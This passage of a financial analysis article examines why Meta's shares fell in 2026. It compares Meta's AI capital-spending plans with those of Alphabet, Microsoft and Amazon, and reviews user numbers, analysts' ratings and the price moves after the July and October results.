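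### Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon

Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon reported results on the same evening as Meta. Alphabet, which owns Google, also raised its 2026 capex forecast, from $175-185 billion to $180-190 billion, and planned another significant increase in 2027. Its shares still closed up more than 9%, at a record high, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

Many commentators attributed the difference to Google's cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies. Kwok wrote that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all have a cloud business to cushion their infrastructure spending, while Meta does not.

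Suppose a bank signs a contract to rent computing power from Google for $300 million a year for five years, and Google buys $1 billion of servers to supply it. Google's investors can see $1.5 billion of future revenue before the servers are running. If Meta buys the same servers for itself, it has no contract that shows investors how much revenue to expect. It may earn more than $1.5 billion from better ads, or much less from an agent that few people pay for.

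Sherwood News' *A tale of two capex increases* reported that Google Cloud's revenue grew 63% to over $20 billion in the quarter. Google had also confirmed that it would start delivering its own AI chips to other companies that year, reportedly including Meta. Sherwood News called Google a landlord and Meta largely a renter, which fairly describes who sells computing power to whom, though Meta owned $195 billion of property and equipment at the end of March. Some of the cloud contracts that worried Meta's shareholders will be revenue for its competitors.

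Meta and Alphabet also answered questions about returns very differently. When Brian Nowak asked Zuckerberg what would show that Meta's investment was on track, Zuckerberg gave no number. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, answered a question about rising capex by pointing to growth in search and cloud revenue and to the cloud backlog, which is the value of signed contracts that Google has not yet fulfilled.

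Having a cloud business may have softened investors' reaction, but it did not guarantee a good one. Microsoft has one of the largest cloud businesses in the world and forecast faster growth for it, but its shares still fell nearly 4% after it projected $190 billion of capex, according to a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. Amazon, which also has a very large cloud business, was down 2% in early trading, according to Vanguard's *Meta shares plummet near 10% after earnings, Google skyrockets* (2026).

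Cloud revenue also covers only part of Alphabet's capital spending. The midpoint of its forecast works out to about $46 billion a quarter, more than twice Google Cloud's revenue. Like Meta, Alphabet pays for much of its AI infrastructure with advertising revenue.

Two other differences may have mattered as much as the cloud:

- **The size of the increase.** Meta raised the midpoint of its forecast by 8%, and Alphabet by less than 3%. (Bloomberg gave Meta's increase as 7.4%, but that is $10 billion divided by the new midpoint instead of the old one.)
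- **The burden relative to sales.** Meta's planned capex was about 60% of its annualized first-quarter revenue. For Alphabet, with revenue of just under $110 billion in the quarter, the figure was about 42%.

Sherwood News added that Alphabet had beaten expectations by more than Meta. The comparison shows that investors were still willing to reward a company for spending more on AI, but not which of Alphabet's advantages they were rewarding.

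### Fewer daily users

Meta's apps had 20 million fewer daily users in March than in December, the first such dip since 2019, according to Sherwood News. Analysts had expected an increase, and the total was about 60 million below their estimate.

Meta attributed the decline in daily users to internet disruptions in Iran and a restriction on WhatsApp in Russia. Li said the number would otherwise have grown from the previous quarter. For that to be true, Meta must have lost at least 20 million daily users in the two countries. This is plausible, since they have more than 230 million people combined, but Meta did not say how many users it lost in each.

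Some investors worried that Meta was running out of people to sign up, and *Story Stocks*, a market commentary, said the dip raised questions about saturation in Meta's core markets. But S&P Global's regional figures show that daily users in the US and Canada, the most profitable market, slightly exceeded expectations, which suggests that market was not saturated. Later results also support Meta's account. It was still adding users in the third quarter, according to MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026), and had about 3.64 billion daily users by October.

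Even a permanent loss of these users would have cost Meta little revenue. Russia has blocked Facebook and Instagram since 2022, and sanctions limit business with both countries. If the dip did much to lower the share price, that was probably because investors didn't fully believe the explanation.

### Lawsuits and Reality Labs

Meta warned in April that trials over the safety of young users "may ultimately result in a material loss." Its later settlement with state attorneys general could cost up to $18.59 billion, only about an eighth of the market value that Meta lost on 30 April. Investors also already knew about the lawsuits, since they were among several risks that Meta said it continued to monitor.

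Losses at Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and glasses, are a weaker explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the division had lost about $80 billion since late 2020, and some shareholders surely resent that. But its first-quarter operating loss narrowed to $4.03 billion from $4.21 billion a year earlier. Analysts had expected a larger loss, so the result should have pushed the shares up, if it affected them at all. The division's revenue fell short of expectations, but at $402 million it is too small to matter much.

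### Why one day's price can't settle the question

Meta published the capex range, the number of users, the revenue forecast and the legal warning in a single press release, so even a minute-by-minute record of the share price could not separate their effects. Li disclosed the $107 billion of new contractual commitments on the call about an hour and a half later, but by then investors were also reading the other companies' results, and analysts' notes followed overnight.

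Analysts and journalists can explain what worried them or the investors they spoke to, but nobody recorded why millions of other shares were traded. Some funds may simply have sold Meta to buy Alphabet. The mood was also poor before the results. Technology shares had fallen the previous day after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for new users and revenue.

The capex increase, together with doubts about what the money would earn, is still the best-supported explanation. The increase was the largest unwelcome surprise in the release, and analysts who lowered their estimates of the shares' value repeatedly cited it. Meta's shares also fell sharply after its next two sets of results, even though the number of users was growing again by then.

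### Analysts on both sides

Analysts at banks and brokers publish a rating and a price target, the price they expect the shares to reach, usually within a year. "Overweight" and "outperform" both mean that they expect the shares to do better than others they could recommend. Jain collected four firms' responses to Meta's results:

| Firm | Rating | Old target | New target | New target compared with $611.91 |
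|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Lowered from overweight to neutral | $825 | $725 | 18% higher |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | Overweight | $850 | $750 | 23% higher |
| Bernstein | Outperform | $900 | $850 | 39% higher |
| Barclays | Overweight | $800 | $830 | 36% higher |

All four price targets were well above the closing price, including the one from JPMorgan, which downgraded the shares. JPMorgan's target was only about 8% above the price before the fall, which better explains its neutral rating.

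Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan wrote that Meta had "a more challenging path to returns on heavy AI capex beyond advertising." He also thought competition was growing among companies that make everything from AI chips to finished products. Maliarenko writes in *Meta shares are down 10% after a strong report* that the bank wanted a clearer explanation of how Meta would earn a return outside advertising, and that it expected new products to take time to build and make money.

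Bernstein and Cantor Fitzgerald kept their favorable ratings but shared some of these concerns. Bernstein found Meta's progress on AI products unclear and its revenue forecast slightly weak. Cantor thought the advertising business was strong and that Meta had several ways to make money from its investments. But it expected higher capital spending to make investors more nervous about returns.

Barclays was the only one of the four to raise its target. Its analysts pointed out that Meta was growing twice as fast as the digital advertising industry while cutting staff, and said Muse Spark made them more confident that the AI spending would pay off. Matt Britzman of the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown also supported Meta, calling it "one of the clearest examples" of heavy investment producing returns in a company's core business.

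Britzman and Anmuth disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Britzman wrote about the advertising business, where Meta could show gains from AI, while Anmuth wrote mainly about everything else. An investor who accepted both arguments would still have to decide how much of the $125-145 billion would help sell ads.

Measures of small investors' sentiment also conflicted. 24/7 Wall St. reported that a measure of sentiment on Reddit fell from 72 before the results to 36 afterwards. On Stocktwits, a social network for traders, Jain found sentiment "extremely bullish" on the morning of the fall.

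### From May to the September high

The shares did not recover quickly. They were still near $611 in mid-May, down 11% in a month when Alphabet gained 16%, according to Moadel's *Meta Platforms Is Down 11% in a Month* (2026).

Meta's shares fell again, by nearly 10%, after it reported second-quarter results on 29 July, according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*. Revenue had grown 28%, but free cash flow had fallen 91% from a year earlier, to $784 million. Zuckerberg's forecast of agents for billions of people did not reassure investors, who could now see the cost of the AI build-out in Meta's cash flow. In April, the shares had fallen almost as much even though free cash flow was far higher than expected, so investors were probably reacting to where spending was heading as well as to the latest quarter.

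Caixin's *Meta股价大跌近7% 资本支出增长阴影盖过智能体火热* (2026) attributed the shares' recovery since the start of September to the Muse agent. The shares reached a 52-week high of $777.59 on 24 September, according to The Bull's *Meta Platforms Shares Fall Negative On Year* (2026). That price was 27% above the April close.

On 12 October the shares gained another 3.6% after the research firm Sensor Tower published data on how many people kept using the agent. According to FinancialContent's *Why Meta (META) shares are getting obliterated today* (2026), 73.3% of new users came back the next day, compared with 41.3% for ChatGPT. But after two weeks the agent had kept 22.5% of its new users and ChatGPT 26.8%. The data may not explain the whole gain, because investors were also hoping for a new Meta model that day, and Meta introduced Muse Wonder.

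### The October results

Technology shares were already falling when Meta reported its third-quarter results. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 4.5% in the week to 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Earnings Put AI Spending Under Scrutiny After Tech Stock Slide* (2026). By the close on 21 October, just before the results came out, Meta's shares had fallen to about $697, 10% below their September high.

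Investors liked the results at first. Revenue and the fourth-quarter revenue forecast both beat expectations, and the shares rose as much as 7% after hours, The Straits Times reported. They were falling by the next morning. They closed down 7% on 22 October, their worst day since July, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings*. Ingham (2026), in *Meta loses $124bn in value*, put the loss in value at more than $124 billion and reported that Meta expected to seek "hundreds of billions of dollars" in new funding for AI, possibly beginning that autumn.

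The reversal gives somewhat better evidence about causes than the April fall, because the news arrived in stages. Investors could see the revenue, the legal charge and the negative free cash flow on the evening of 21 October, when the shares were rising. Attention then turned to Meta's quarterly filing, which disclosed about $825 billion of future commitments, up from almost $700 billion in July. FinancialContent reported that $121.41 billion of the non-cancelable contracts was due in 2027. The March figure for 2027 was $47.65 billion.

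Other news may also have contributed to the fall. Hours before the results, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion. Investors also learned that the company would give Zuckerberg non-voting shares, which he could sell to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires without losing control of Meta. Ingham reported that Zuckerberg had told the board he was considering leaving California. Brad Erickson of RBC Capital Markets saw the deal as a sign that the board supported Zuckerberg, and noted that long-term shareholders had made a lot of money under him.

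The wider market also fell that day. The Nasdaq lost 2.6%, Nvidia 4.4% and SpaceX 9.1%. Subtracting the Nasdaq's fall from Meta's 7% fall leaves about 4.4 percentage points as a simple estimate of the effect of Meta's own news. This is probably too low, because Meta is part of the index and its spending plans helped to bring down other AI shares. The same subtraction would barely change the April figure, since the Nasdaq was flat that morning while Meta was down nearly 10%.

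By 27 October, Meta's shares had fallen close to 19% from their September high, to around $630, and had lost all their gains for the year. More than half of that decline came before the October results, when Meta had little bad news of its own and technology shares were generally weak.

Some analysts remained optimistic. Stephen Ju of UBS wrote after the results that Meta was entering a "capex harvest cycle," in which three years of investment in AI models were starting to improve advertising and bring people to its AI products. He thought using versions of Muse to choose ads and posts could raise revenue in 2027 and 2028 above his forecasts.

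The sell-off in AI stocks continued through November. *Kehrt der KI-Hype zurück?* (2026), a German market commentary from 27 November, said that Meta's shares had had a difficult few weeks since the October results but had been struggling before then. Xinhua reported the Nasdaq at 24,187 on 4 December, which was 7% below its close on 22 October and slightly below its level on the morning of Meta's April fall. By then investors were lowering their valuations of companies across the AI industry, so the weakness in Meta's shares during these weeks is poorer evidence about Meta itself than the April fall was.

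Meta's share price will drop again in January 2027 because shareholders will receive one new non-voting share for each share they own. Meta expects this to affect the price like a two-for-one stock split, according to Kiplinger. A $600 share would become two shares worth about $300 each, so the total value of a shareholder's investment would stay about the same.
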